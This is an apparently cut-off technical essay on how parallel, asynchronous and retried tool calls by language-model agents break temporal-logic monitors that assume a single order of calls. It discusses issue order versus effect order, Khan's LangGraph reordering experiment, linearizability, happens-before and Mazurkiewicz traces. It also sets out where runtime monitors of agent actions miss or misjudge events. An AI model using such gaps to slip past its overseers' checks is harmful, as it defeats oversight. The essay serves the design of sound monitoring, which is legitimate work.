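# Parallel, asynchronous and retried tool calls, and temporal rules that assume a single order

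## Tool-call logs, temporal rules and the order they assume

A language-model agent is a language model connected to other software, so its output can have effects outside the conversation, such as cancelling a booking, deleting a file or refunding a customer. The agent acts through tool calls, which are requests for a piece of software to do one thing. Each call consists of a name, such as `issue_refund`, and arguments, such as an order number and an amount. Many of the rules that businesses want agents to follow concern the order of these calls. For example, an agent might have to check who a customer is before paying them, or ask before deleting anything. Over the past year or so, several research groups have written such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about before and after, and used a program to check the log of the agent's calls against them.

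A tool-call log puts its entries in a single order, even if the events it records had none. This hardly matters for an agent that waits for each result before making the next call, because the order of the entries matches the order of events. But agents now send several calls at once, continue working while a slow call is still running, and repeat calls that seem to have failed. In these cases, it is much less clear what can be inferred from the order of the entries.

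### The agent loop and the log it leaves

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's basic loop with a few transition rules. *Infer* gives the model its context (the instructions and everything that has happened so far) and collects its output. *Invoke* finds a tool call in that output and records it in the context. *Execute* runs the tool, which may change the tool's data, and stores the result. *Feedback* appends the result to the context, and the loop starts again at *Infer*. If the output contains no tool call, it goes to the user as text and the session ends.

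The bookkeeping around these rules has one slot for a pending call and one for a pending result, and *Infer* applies only when both are empty. So the model can't emit a second call until the first has run and its result has joined the context. The model therefore emits calls in the same order that the tools execute them and return their results.

Agent-C, the enforcement system that Kamath and colleagues build on this loop, keeps a trace, which is a function from the natural numbers to events. Each event consists of the tool, its input, some facts about the tools' data read just before the call, and the output. An event "happened at time *t*" if the trace maps *t* to it, so time here means only a position in the list.

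*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a language for scoring and enforcing procedures, records step *i* of a run as a tuple (nᵢ, aᵢ, rᵢ, i) containing the tool's name, arguments, result and position. The positions again define a total order, in which call *i* precedes call *j* exactly when i < j. The tuple contains no other information about time. The predicate Before(t₁, t₂), for instance, holds when tool t₁'s first position in the list is smaller than tool t₂'s.

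Some systems record more events than their rules count as steps. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a monitoring framework whose session history holds every event at the interface, including each tool's return as a separate event. The rules apply to a shorter trace with one position per agent action. A return fills in the result field of its call without adding a position, so "next" means the agent's next action, even if a result arrives in between.

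Recorded logs often contain even less information. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, examined three public collections of agent runs that researchers use to test security: AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge. All three preserve the order of the calls but lack real timestamps, so anyone checking a temporal rule can use only that order.

### Rules on finite traces

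A linear trace is a finite sequence of events in which every event comes before or after every other. Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic in 1977 for infinite sequences. Agent sessions end, so work on agents mostly uses the finite-trace version that Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi set out in 2013. A formula is true or false at each position in a trace, and the trace satisfies the formula if it is true at the first position. Seven operators are enough for everything below.

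| Operator | Name | Holds at a position when |
|---|---|---|
| G φ | always | φ holds there and at every later position |
| F φ | eventually | φ holds there or at some later position |
| X φ | next | a next position exists and φ holds at it |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ holds there or later, and φ holds at every position before that |
| φ W ψ | weak until | φ U ψ holds, or φ holds all the way to the end |
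| O φ | once | φ holds there or at some earlier position |
| Y φ | previous | a previous position exists and φ holds at it |

The last two look backwards; *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026) explains "once" as "at least once in the past" and calls the other one "yesterday". On a finite trace, X φ is false at the last position for every φ, since there is no next position, but a separate "weak next" operator is true there. Finiteness can also simplify nested operators. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (Chiariello, Fionda and colleagues, 2024) points out that G F φ, which means that φ keeps recurring forever on an infinite trace, just means that φ holds at the last position on a finite one.

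The logic allows several things to be true at one position, so it could in principle represent two simultaneous calls, but in practice people usually give this up. Chiariello and colleagues work with Declare, a widely used set of rule templates for business processes, and say that the standard assumption in that field is that exactly one activity occurs in each state. Barbaro, Varricchione and colleagues (2025) make the same assumption in *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells*. A log with one tool call per position has the same structure.

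Suppose a customer wants a refund. The agent starts an identity check, *v*, which runs in the background. It issues the refund, *r*, and then sends an email, *e*, confirming the refund. The log lists the three calls as v r e, at positions 0, 1 and 2. The company has four rules.

| Rule | Formula | On the log v r e |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No refund before the check | ¬r W v | Satisfied: v is at 0, r at 1 |
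| 2. Every refund is eventually followed by an email | G(r → F e) | Satisfied: e is at 2 |
| 3. At most one refund | G(r → ¬X F r) | Satisfied: no r after position 1 |
| 4. The email is the very next event after the refund | G(r → X e) | Satisfied: e is at 2, directly after r |

These ordinary rules are templates in Declare: rule 1 is Precedence, rule 2 is Response, rule 3 is AtMostOne and rule 4 is ChainResponse. Rule 1 also has an equivalent form that looks back from the refund, G(r → O v), which means that whenever a refund occurs, a check has occurred in the past. Kekatos and colleagues use this form to require an approval before a destructive action.

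Not every system can express all four rules. Agent-C's language has predicates for "before", "after" and "in sequence", which express rules 1 and 2 directly and rule 3 by negation (there is no sequence of one refund followed by another). It has no "next" operator, so it cannot express rule 4, though Kamath and colleagues say they could add one.

### Checking a rule before the call runs

Evaluating a rule on a finished log, as in the table above, comes too late to stop a refund. Stopping one requires a monitor, a program that reads events as they arrive and computes a verdict on the prefix, the part of the trace it has seen so far.

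A prefix of a run doesn't always determine whether a rule is satisfied. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard scheme of four monitoring states. A rule is permanently satisfied if the prefix and every continuation satisfy it, and permanently violated if neither the prefix nor any continuation does. It is currently satisfied if the prefix satisfies it but some continuation would violate it, and currently violated if the prefix violates it but some continuation would satisfy it. While the run is still going, only the permanent states give a verdict of "satisfied" or "violated". The other two mean "not yet decided" and become final when the session ends.

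| Log so far | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied | currently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| v r | permanently satisfied | currently violated | currently satisfied | currently violated |
| v r e | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied | currently satisfied | currently satisfied |

After v, rule 1 can no longer be broken, because any later refund will have a check before it. A second refund could always break rule 3 later.

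Monitors commonly compute these states in one of two ways. A monitor can translate the rule into a finite automaton in advance and then move from state to state as events arrive. Or it can rewrite the rule after each event into whatever remains to be checked, which is called progression. For rule 2, reading r leaves the obligation "F e, and still rule 2", and reading e then satisfies F e and leaves only rule 2. Winkler and colleagues found that progression handled 18% more of their benchmarks for the basic logic, because the automata for large formulas took too long to build. Where both methods finished, the automaton was about twice as fast. Both methods compute the same states from the same sequence, so the choice affects only the amount of computation.

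To enforce a rule, the monitor has to act before the tool runs. In AgentLTL, it appends the proposed call to the prefix, evaluates the rules on the result, and lets the call run only if no enforceable rule is definitively violated. A rule is enforceable if it has a bad prefix, which is a finite beginning that violates the rule however the log continues. A log that opens with r is a bad prefix for rule 1, two refunds form one for rule 3, and r followed by anything except e forms one for rule 4. Rule 2 has none, because the missing email could always be the next call, so Elkoussy and Perez check rules of this kind only after the run ends.

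Agent-C makes a similar check with an automatic solver, which looks for a way to complete the trace, including the new call, without breaking the rules. ContrAgent removes a rejected call from the trace so that it doesn't count against later ones. It also prompts the agent to make calls that the rules still require. Under rule 4, it would tell the agent right after the refund to send the email next, and would reject any other call. Under rule 2, it would wait until the end of the session and then remind the agent to send the email if it hadn't already.

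Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. It raised conformance with the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. However, they measured conformance by analysing finished traces, and the loop that produced those traces allowed only one outstanding call at a time. The results are good evidence about agents that work under that limit, but they don't extend to agents whose calls overlap.

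### What a linear trace takes for granted

*Each call is a single instant.* The log gives each call one position, although a call has a beginning, an effect and a return. An asynchronous call, one whose result the agent doesn't wait for, breaks this assumption. The log can have v at position 0 even though the identity check is still running when the refund goes out, and once the result arrives, it reads v r e just as if the check had finished first. This is a problem for rules that depend on results. One Agent-C rule lets the agent open an order only if an earlier lookup returned the user who owns that order. The monitor can always inspect the lookup's output if the agent waits for it, but if the lookup runs in the background, the monitor may have to decide while the result field is still empty. Kamath and colleagues also assume that no other process changes the tools' data, but a check running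 in the background could well change it.

Temporal rules assume that any two events have an order, and that this order is the same in the world as in the log. Parallel calls break this assumption. If the model emits calls v and r in a single turn (one output of the model), the log still has to list one above the other, even though the two services may have acted in the opposite order or at overlapping times. A partial order avoids this choice because it can leave a pair of events unordered. Elkoussy and Perez recognize the difficulty and name non-interference between parallel tool calls as a property that their logic can't express.

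On Elkoussy and Perez's benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4% of runs without enforcement, but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall sequence of calls. They suspect that many such failures come from shortcuts, such as batching sequential calls into parallel steps. The benchmark's tools are arithmetic functions that keep no state, so swapping two calls changes nothing if neither uses the other's result. Some of the failed checks may therefore concern an order that made no difference, though the pass rates alone don't show how many.

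*Each intended action appears once.* Retried calls break this assumption. If the agent issues the refund, gets no response and sends it again, the log contains two entries for one intended refund, and rule 3 fails whether the customer received the money once or twice. AgentLTL has a predicate that counts calls to a tool by counting positions in the list. This count is correct for a rule about how often the agent requested a refund, but it may be wrong for a rule about how often the customer was paid.

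Better logs would help with some of this. Kekatos and colleagues propose that every event carry twelve fields, among them a timestamp, a session identifier, an approval identifier and the state before and after. They note that the software running the agent has all of these when it makes a call, so recording them would take little extra work. But the proposal gives each event only one timestamp, which can't show both when a call began and when it took effect. None of the twelve fields marks one entry as a repeat of another, either.

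## The moments of a tool call and the different orders they give

A log gives a tool call a single position, but that position stands for at least four moments. First, the model emits the call in its output. Second, the service behind the tool receives the request. Third, the call takes effect, for example when a payment service moves the money, or, if the call only reads data, when the service reads it. Fourth, the agent's software adds the result to the transcript, which the model reads before its next turn.

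Which of two calls comes first can depend on which of these moments is used to order them. Suppose the agent emits the identity check *v* and the refund *r* in one turn, and its software sends both at once. Here is one possible timeline, in seconds.

| Moment | Check *v* | Refund *r* | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model emits the call | 0.0 | 0.1 | v r |
| The service receives it | 0.8 | 0.5 | r v |
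| It takes effect | 1.2 | 2.0 | v r |
| Its result enters the transcript | 2.9 | 2.3 | r v |

The request for the check travels slowly, so the refund request arrives first. The refund then waits in a queue while the identity service performs the check. The identity service is slow to reply, so the refund's result comes back first. Rule 1, which forbids a refund before the check, holds for the order in which the model emitted the calls (the issue order) and the order in which they changed the world (the effect order), but fails for the order in which the requests arrived and the order in which the results came back.

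If the check takes effect at 2.2 seconds instead of 1.2, the money goes out before the check is done, which the rule should prevent. No other number in the table has to change, so a log of the other three moments would look the same in both cases.

Most agent logs record the issue order. A transcript lists calls in the order the model wrote them, and ContrAgent's trace, which has one position per agent action, follows the same order. Some logs also record the order in which results came back. The effect order is usually missing because calls take effect inside the service, where the agent's software can't observe them.

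*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) responds to this by defining correctness on a separate history of external effects. In one example, an agent books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel. Both calls succeed, but together they break a condition that the workflow has to maintain. Reordering the bookings wouldn't help, so some failures of parallel calls have nothing to do with order. But checking even a rule about the total spent requires knowing which effects happened, and a list of calls is only indirect evidence of that.

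### Several calls in one turn

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all let a model request several tool calls in one turn. Each call has an identifier, and the developer's software attaches the same identifier to the result, so the model can match results to calls regardless of the order in which the calls finished.

Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* explains that Claude may request several tool calls at once by default and that the interface doesn't prescribe an execution order. Developers can run the calls concurrently, in the order they appear, or in some mixture. Anthropic suggests running independent, read-only calls in parallel and considering sequential execution for tools that have side effects or share state. For Anthropic's computer and browser tools, the software must run a batch in the order given and stop at the first failure. In every case, all the results go back together in the next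 message.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* described calls in a single turn as "unordered" and said that Claude issues dependent calls in separate turns. If so, a monitor can't infer anything about the model's intent from seeing v listed before r within a turn. The current version drops the word "unordered" and treats running a batch in order of appearance as a valid strategy for dependent calls. The order in which the model issues calls within a turn may therefore now reflect its intent, but the interface still doesn't guarantee that anything follows that order.

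Both versions also note that Claude may batch calls that depend on each other. If one fails because its prerequisite hasn't finished, the developer returns the error and Claude issues the call again. This works when Claude tries to read a file that doesn't exist yet, because the read fails. But a refund doesn't fail because an identity check is still running, unless the payment service requires the check. The calls that rule 1 covers may therefore produce no error to recover from.

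OpenAI's *Function calling* describes a similar arrangement and advises developers to assume that a response contains several calls. OpenAI's built-in tools can't be part of a parallel batch. Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* describes parallel calls as a feature for independent functions. It says developers can append results in any order as the calls complete, but later asks for them in the order of the requests. The results in a Gemini agent's transcript could follow either instruction, so their order is weak evidence of the order in which the calls completed.

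Anthropic and OpenAI let developers turn off parallel calls. Claude makes at most one call per turn under the default settings when `disable_parallel_tool_use` is true, and setting OpenAI's `parallel_tool_calls` to false has the same effect. A newer version of Google's guide, *Chamada de função com a API Gemini*, lists four modes for controlling tool use, none of which limits the model to one call. Prompts can also change how often a model makes parallel calls. Anthropic offers wording that encourages them, and a sentence for limiting them to independent calls.

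### How frameworks run a batch

Many developers leave execution to a framework, which usually runs all the tool calls in a turn concurrently by default. Strands Agents, an open-source framework, does this in its Python and TypeScript versions, and offers a sequential executor for cases where order matters, such as taking a screenshot and then emailing it. Oracle's agent framework has a similar opt-in setting that applies to the whole agent.

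LangChain's LangGraph framework has a component called ToolNode that runs tool calls. According to an answer in the LangChain forum thread *How to use Command in Tool without using ToolNode*, ToolNode runs the calls in parallel and then combines their outputs. In asynchronous code it uses `asyncio.gather`, a standard Python function that starts several tasks, waits for all of them and returns their results in the order the program listed the tasks. You therefore can't tell from a result's position in that list when its task finished.

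Limiting the model to one call per turn and running a batch sequentially both put the check before the refund. With one call per turn, the model receives the result of the check before it decides whether to request the refund, whereas in a batch it has already requested both. If the identity service reports that the customer is not who they claim to be, the call has still succeeded, so a sequential executor that stops only at errors will still issue the refund.

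Concurrent execution also makes a batch harder to stop. In Strands Agents, cancelling a sequential batch midway prevents the remaining calls from starting. In a concurrent batch, every call has already started, so each tool has to check for the cancellation itself.

The providers' switches don't always work through a framework, either. In the LangChain forum thread *How to specify sequential tool execution*, a user tried to set `parallel_tool_calls` to false in two places and reported that neither attempt worked. This is one user's experience, and the cause may be how they configured the agent. Still, anyone who relies on such a switch should check that the agent's turns contain only one call.

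### Tool-effect reordering in LangGraph

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, gives a precise definition of the mismatch between issue order and effect order. The record of an operation contains two sequences: *io*, the effects in the order in which the agent meant to issue them, and *co*, the effects in the order in which the runtime (the software that runs the calls) actually released them to the outside world. An operation shows tool-effect reordering when three conditions hold:

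- |*io*| ≥ 2, so there are at least two effects;
- *co* ≠ *io*;
- *co* is a permutation of *io*, so both contain the same effects the same number of times.

The last condition excludes lost and duplicated effects, such as a refund that the customer receives twice. The definition includes harmless swaps, because it counts any difference in order between the two sequences, whether or not the difference matters. Most of Khan's paper concerns several agents sharing data, but this anomaly can occur with only one. In the smallest example that Khan's model-checking software found, a single agent issues two writes and the runtime commits them in reverse order.

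To see whether this happens in released software, Khan gave three models a task with five tools meant to run in this order: `create_database`, `run_migrations`, `seed_reference_data`, `build_search_index` and `enable_live_traffic`. The prompt stated the task and the tools but didn't ask for parallel calls. LangGraph's ToolNode (version 1.2.5) executed whatever calls the model emitted. When a model put several of these calls in one turn, it wrote them in the right order, so the intended order came from the model.

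| Model | Turns with several calls | Of these, effects out of order |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 30 of 30 | 22 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 of 30 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 30 | none |

ToolNode started all the calls in a turn at once, and each took effect when it finished. In some runs, the test system sent live traffic to a database that it hadn't created yet. A control supports this explanation, because no reordering occurred when Khan gave every tool the same delay. With unequal delays, the calls in every run took effect in order from the shortest delay to the longest.

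Larger batches of calls took effect out of order more often. This happened in 4 of gpt-4o-mini's 12 turns with two calls and in all 18 of its turns with five. Two calls have only one possible wrong order, while five have 119.

In all 33 turns with several calls, the transcript listed the results in issue order, including the 24 in which the effects had happened in a different order. `asyncio.gather` normally returns results this way. A monitor reading the transcript would therefore find that a rule such as "no live traffic before the database exists" held in every run. That verdict would be correct about the order in which the model issued the calls but, in some runs, wrong about what happened to the database.

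A transcript doesn't always keep the order in which calls were issued, though. In *Race Condition with Parallel Tool Calls*, a LangGraph user describes several agents that share one message history. The results of parallel calls were added to the history as they arrived, and a message from another agent was added between them. OpenAI's interface then rejected the conversation because results were missing from the required place. To interpret the order of a transcript, a reader first has to find out which software wrote it.

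Khan then replaced the default executor with one that waits for each call to return before starting the next. It produced no reorderings on the same 33 batches, and Khan reports a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 9.1% for the rate. The result needs little statistical support, because an executor that waits for each return can't put the effects out of order if every tool finishes its effect before it returns. A tool that starts a background job and returns immediately doesn't meet this condition. Waiting also makes the batch slower, since it takes as long as all the calls combined instead of only the longest one.

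Khan also proves that a runtime can keep the order while running all the calls concurrently. The runtime releases effect *k* only when calls 0 to *k* have all completed. The release time is the latest of those completion times, so it can't decrease as *k* grows, whatever order the calls finish in. But the runtime must be able to hold back an effect after the call has done its work. It could hold back an email draft, for instance, but not a refund that takes effect inside the payment service before the call returns.

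### How far the experiment generalizes

The executor and the models' calls in the experiment were real, but Khan simulated the tools' effects and delays. The 22 reorderings in 30 turns therefore reflect the delays Khan chose and gpt-4o-mini's tendency to batch calls, and can't be used to estimate how often deployed agents have this problem. Khan makes the same point, and describes the work as showing that the defect exists and how it arises. The experiment also covers only one framework and single turns. It does establish that ToolNode, as released, lets effects happen out of order and that the transcript doesn't show it. I expect any executor that starts calls together and sorts their results afterwards to do the same.

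The three models are older than those in the providers' current examples, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and newer models may batch calls differently. In a recorded run in Anthropic's Claude Cookbook, Claude requests the weather and the time in one turn, which Anthropic calls the common case on current models. In Khan's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 issued one call per turn across 60 turns and two versions of the prompt. Both results would fit a model that batches independent calls and separates dependent ones, because the weather and the time are independent, whereas each step of the database task depends on the one before it. The interface doesn't guarantee that a model will always distinguish the two kinds of call.

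LangGraph's default seems to be the same as when Khan tested it. LangChain's reference page for `ToolNode` still describes it as managing parallel execution, and `create_agent`, which LangChain recommends for standard agents, uses it internally. In June 2026, Khan found no option for preserving the order in which calls were issued, and cited a user's request for one in the JavaScript version of LangGraph. It is less clear whether a later release has added one.

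### When a call can count as one instant

A call that takes several seconds can sometimes count as a single event. In 1990 Maurice Herlihy and Jeannette Wing gave a condition for this, which they called linearizability. They describe a run as a history of invocations and responses, which are the starts and returns of operations. Operation *a* precedes operation *b* if *a*'s response comes before *b*'s invocation. Two operations overlap if neither precedes the other. Each process in their model waits for a response before its next invocation, so an agent that sends three calls at once counts as three processes.

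A history is linearizable if its operations can be put in a single sequence that keeps *a* before *b* whenever *a* precedes *b*, and if the service would return the same results by running them one at a time in that sequence. An operation that never got a response may be left out or included with a suitable response. Each completed operation then behaves as if it happened at one instant between its invocation and its response.

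For example, suppose a customer has received no refunds. A refund of 60 euros starts at second 0 and returns at second 5, and a lookup of the total refunded runs from second 1 to second 3. The refund must come first in the sequence if the lookup returns 60, and second if it returns 0. Either result is acceptable because the two calls overlap. But if the lookup runs from second 6 to second 7 and still returns 0, no allowed sequence can explain the result. The service isn't linearizable, perhaps because the lookup read an outdated copy of the data.

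The results of calls can thus show their order when their times don't. This doesn't help with the identity check and the refund if neither result depends on the other. Herlihy and Wing proved that a history is linearizable exactly when its part for each object is linearizable. So if the identity service and the payment service are each linearizable, some single sequence fits all the calls. But when the check and the refund overlap, both v r and r v may fit, and the theorem doesn't determine which order occurred.

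Khan argues that linearizability assumes operations take a bounded amount of time, and so doesn't apply directly to agents. The definition sets no time limit, but the objection is stronger for the operations in Khan's paper, which include the time a model spends generating text between reading data and acting on it. For a single tool call, the definition works well as long as the log accurately records when the call ended.

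Logs often record timeouts incorrectly. Suppose the agent's software sends the refund at second 0 and stops waiting at second 30, but the refund takes effect at second 45 (a late commit). A lookup at second 35 returns 0, and another at second 50 returns 60. If the log records the timeout as the refund's response, the refund must have taken effect by second 30, so the total returned at second 35 would appear wrong. If the log records the timeout as proof that the refund failed, the total returned at second 50 would appear wrong instead.

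The history makes sense only if the refund is still open after second 30. Then the sequence is lookup, refund, lookup, and every result is correct. Herlihy and Wing's definition allows this because the refund has an invocation and no response. A timeout only records that the caller stopped waiting. A call that timed out therefore overlaps with everything the agent does afterwards, and the log can't show that its effect came before any later event without further evidence.

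Some calls take effect at more than one moment, even when they return normally. Khan gives the example of a tool that sends an email and then updates a shared record. The recipient can read the email before other agents can see the update. If a rule mentions both effects, the log needs a separate event for each.

### Logging the start and the end

A log can avoid some false claims about order by recording when each call started and when it returned. If a call takes effect at some point in this interval, and the check returns before the refund starts, then

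effect(*v*) ≤ end(*v*) < start(*r*) ≤ effect(*r*),

so the check took effect first. If the intervals overlap, the inequalities don't settle the order. For the timeline at the start of this section, with both requests leaving at 0.2 seconds and a confirmation email *e* afterwards, the log would contain these intervals.

| Call | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Check *v* | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| Refund *r* | 0.2 | 2.3 |
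| Email *e* | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The email comes after both other calls, so the log is enough to confirm that an email followed the refund, as rule 2 requires. Rule 1 requires the check to come before the refund, but those two calls overlap, so their order can't be determined from the log. The check could have taken effect at 1.2 seconds or at 2.2 seconds with the same logged intervals.

Frameworks already produce much of this information. Strands Agents emits events before and after each tool call, and Oracle's framework emits them when a tool starts and when it completes. The events of concurrent calls can interleave, for example as start *v*, start *r*, end *r*, end *v*. This list is easy to misread because it is a linear trace. The refund returned before the check did, but it may still have taken effect after the check, as it did in the original timeline.

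Narrower intervals leave fewer pairs unordered. If each service reported when its call took effect, the log would show 1.2 seconds for the check and 2.0 for the refund. But these times come from two clocks. The 0.8-second gap shows that the check came first if each clock is accurate to within 0.1 seconds, but the calls are unordered again if each clock may be off by half a second.

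## Partial orders of tool calls and when two calls are independent

Some pairs of calls have a definite order even when no clock is accurate enough to show it. If the agent copies the refund's confirmation number into the email, the refund came first, because the number didn't exist before then. In 1978 Leslie Lamport based a definition on this kind of reasoning. His happens-before relation, written →, has three rules:

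- If *a* and *b* are events in the same process and *a* comes first, then *a* → *b*.
- If *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is its receipt, then *a* → *b*.
- If *a* → *b* and *b* → *c*, then *a* → *c*.

Two events are concurrent if neither happens before the other, even if one occurred an hour earlier by the clock. The happens-before relation only describes whether information from one event could have reached the other, so *a* → *b* means that *a* could have influenced *b*, not that it did.

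### Where the order in an agent run comes from

*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) applies this idea to workflows with several agents. Each agent has a lifeline, the sequence of its own events. Each message links a send event on one lifeline to a receive event on another. Chains of these links make up the causal order.

Tool calls need a little more, because their effects happen inside services and not on the agent's lifeline. Suppose the agent starts the identity check *v*, issues the refund *r* without waiting for the check, and writes the email *e* once it has the refund's confirmation. If each service counts as a process of its own, the run contains two chains:

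issue(*v*) → effect(*v*)

issue(*v*) → issue(*r*) → effect(*r*) → return(*r*) → issue(*e*) → effect(*e*)

So the refund took effect before the email did. The agent issued the check first, and the check took effect some time later, but no chain links that effect to the refund's or the email's, so it is concurrent with both.

Chains between effects have three main sources in an agent run. If the agent's software waits for all the results of one turn before it asks the model for the next, every call in the earlier turn precedes every call in the later one, even if the model ignored the results. A call that takes an argument from another call's result must come after that call, and this can happen within a single turn if the software fills in arguments while the batch is running. When one agent messages another, every call whose result the first agent had when it sent the message precedes whatever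 the second agent does after reading it. All of this assumes that a tool finishes its work before it returns.

A plain log doesn't contain these links, so someone has to record or reconstruct them. *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (2026) describes a graph with links of four kinds:

- from a write to a later read of the same piece of state;
- from a result that returns an identifier to a later call that uses it;
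- between a model's message and the calls in it;
- between a call and its result.

The runtime logs both sides of each write, so the first kind of link doesn't have to be inferred. The second depends on an exact match, so it would miss a value the model had changed, such as a total calculated from two prices. The third links parallel calls to their message but not to one another, which is right because one decision produced them all. But the graph also links every event to the next one in the log, so anyone who wants the partial order has to leave those links out.

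*Cordon* (2026) uses a narrower relation, in which one event depends on an earlier one only if information or state from the earlier event actually influenced it. That influence may pass through a model's decision, which can draw on anything in the model's context, so showing that a result could have influenced a later call is much easier than showing that it did.

*Causal-Temporal Event Graphs* (2026) gives each event a single causal parent, which suits an agent that delegates work to subagents. But an email that quotes the results of two parallel calls has two direct causes, and a single parent can't represent both. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), Luan, Yu and colleagues replay failed runs of multi-agent systems from a dependency graph. They store the observed order of events separately, because the same graph may allow several schedules. A tool-call log could also store both, so that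 readers can tell which parts of the observed order were necessary.

### Linearizations and how many there are

Happens-before is a partial order, which means that no event comes before itself, and that if *a* comes before *b* and *b* before *c*, then *a* comes before *c*. A partial order is total if it orders every pair. A linearization of a partial order is a total order of the same events that keeps every pair the partial order fixes. (Herlihy and Wing's linearizability asks for more, because the results of the calls must also fit the sequence.)

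The running example requires only that *r* come before *e*, so it has three linearizations: *v r e*, *r v e* and *r e v*. You can count them by taking each event that could come first and adding up the linearizations of the rest. Starting with *v* leaves one, *r e*, and starting with *r* leaves two, because *v* and *e* can come in either order.

The number of linearizations grows quickly as unordered calls are added. Five unordered calls have 5! = 120 linearizations. Suppose an agent makes four parallel calls in each of three turns, with a barrier between turns where the software waits for all four results. Each turn then has 4! = 24 possible orders, and the whole run has 24³ = 13,824. Without the barriers, the same twelve calls would have 12! = 479,001,600 possible orders. Graham Brightwell and Peter Winkler proved in 1991 that counting linearizations is #P-complete, so no known algorithm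 counts them quickly for every partial order.

### A set of sequences or one partial order

Interleaving semantics describes concurrency with a set of sequences, one for each order in which the events could occur. Partial-order semantics treats a run as one object in which some pairs of events have no order. For the three turns of four calls, interleaving semantics gives 13,824 sequences, while partial-order semantics gives twelve events and 32 direct links, since each call in a turn precedes all four calls in the next.

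Partial-order semantics can also distinguish runtimes that interleaving semantics cannot. For example, one runtime might send *v* and *r* together, while another picks one of them at random, waits for its result and then sends the other. In interleaving semantics, both runtimes have the same two sequences, *v r* and *r v*. In partial-order semantics, the first has one possible run, with the calls unordered, and the second has two, each with a fixed order. This matters in practice because only the second runtime can ever cancel the refund after a failed check.

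Elkoussy and Perez's traces belong to the interleaving view, since a trace can contain either *v r* or *r v* but can't leave *v* and *r* unordered.

### Mazurkiewicz traces

In the 1970s Antoni Mazurkiewicz connected the two views by grouping together sequences that differ only in the order of independent actions. The definition in Leucker's *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) starts with a finite set of actions, Σ, and an independence relation *I* on them. The relation is symmetric, so if *a* is independent of *b*, then *b* is independent of *a*, and irreflexive, so no action is independent of itself. Any two actions that *I* doesn't relate are dependent.

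Two sequences are equivalent if you can turn one into the other by repeatedly swapping neighbouring independent actions. A Mazurkiewicz trace is a whole class of equivalent sequences. In the running example, let the check be independent of the refund and of the email, and let the refund and the email depend on each other. Starting from *v r e*, you can swap *v* with *r* to get *r v e*, and then *v* with *e* to get *r e v*. No further swap gives a new sequence, because *e* and *r* can't be swapped. The class therefore contains the same three sequences as before.

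Leucker's own example has three actions, *a*, *b* and *d*, of which only *a* and *b* are independent. Think of *a* as reading a product's price, *b* as reading its stock, and *d* as updating the product. The sequence *abdbabd* belongs to a class of six:

- *abdbabd*, *abdabbd*, *abdbbad*
- *badbabd*, *badabbd*, *badbbad*

The reads between two updates can swap places, but no read can move past an update. The sequence *adabbbd* has the same letters but isn't in the class. We can check this without trying swaps by deleting every letter except those in one group of mutually dependent actions, then comparing what remains of each sequence. Keeping *a* and *d* gives *adad* for both. Keeping *b* and *d* gives *bdbbd* for the first sequence and *dbbbd* for the second, so a stock reading has moved past an update. Two sequences are equivalent exactly when the remaining letters match for every such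 group.

Each class corresponds to one partial order, and the sequences in the class are its linearizations. The partial order fixes the order of any two events with dependent actions. A rule is order-invariant if it gives the same verdict on every sequence in a class. Rule 1, which forbids a refund before the check, isn't order-invariant here, because *v r e* satisfies it and *r v e* violates it.

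### An unknown order and an irrelevant one

The running example gives the same three sequences whether you start from happens-before or from independence, so it's easy to confuse calls whose order the log doesn't establish with calls whose order makes no difference. In the first case, exactly one of the linearizations describes the order in which the calls took effect, and the log doesn't show which. In the second, all of them lead to the same results and final state.

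Suppose a shop's agent refunds 60 euros to Ana and 50 euros to Ben. It sends both calls in one turn, and the log doesn't show which took effect first.

| Calls sent together | If Ana's refund is first | If Ana's refund is second | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's and Ben's refunds, 500 euros in the shop's account | Both succeed, 390 left | Both succeed, 390 left | Yes |
| Ana's and Ben's refunds, 100 euros in the shop's account | Ben's fails, 40 left | Ana's fails, 50 left | No |
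| Ana's refund and a lookup of her total refunds | Lookup returns 60 | Lookup returns 0 | No |

The third pair leaves the same final state in either order, but the lookup's result depends on the order, and the agent may act on that result. The result also shows which call came first, as in the earlier example of a refund and a lookup. Two successful refunds from a full account don't show which came first, but the shop's accounts end up the same either way.

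The order of two calls can matter a great deal even when the log doesn't record it. In Khan's test, the order determined whether the database existed before live traffic reached it. A log can also record an order that doesn't matter, as when an agent looks up the weather in one turn and the time in the next.

Leucker describes independence as grounds for inferring that unobserved runs are possible. If *a* and *b* are independent and *a* occurred first, then *b* could have occurred first instead. This is often true of parallel threads in a program, but it can fail for agents. Suppose an agent waits for an identity check and issues a refund only because the check succeeded. If the check and the refund use different data, the services would reach the same state in either order, but the agent would not have issued the refund before it had the result. Because a model's decision can create a dependency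 that the tools don't have, an independence relation for agent runs has to account for happens-before order as well as the tools' data.

### Why tool names aren't enough

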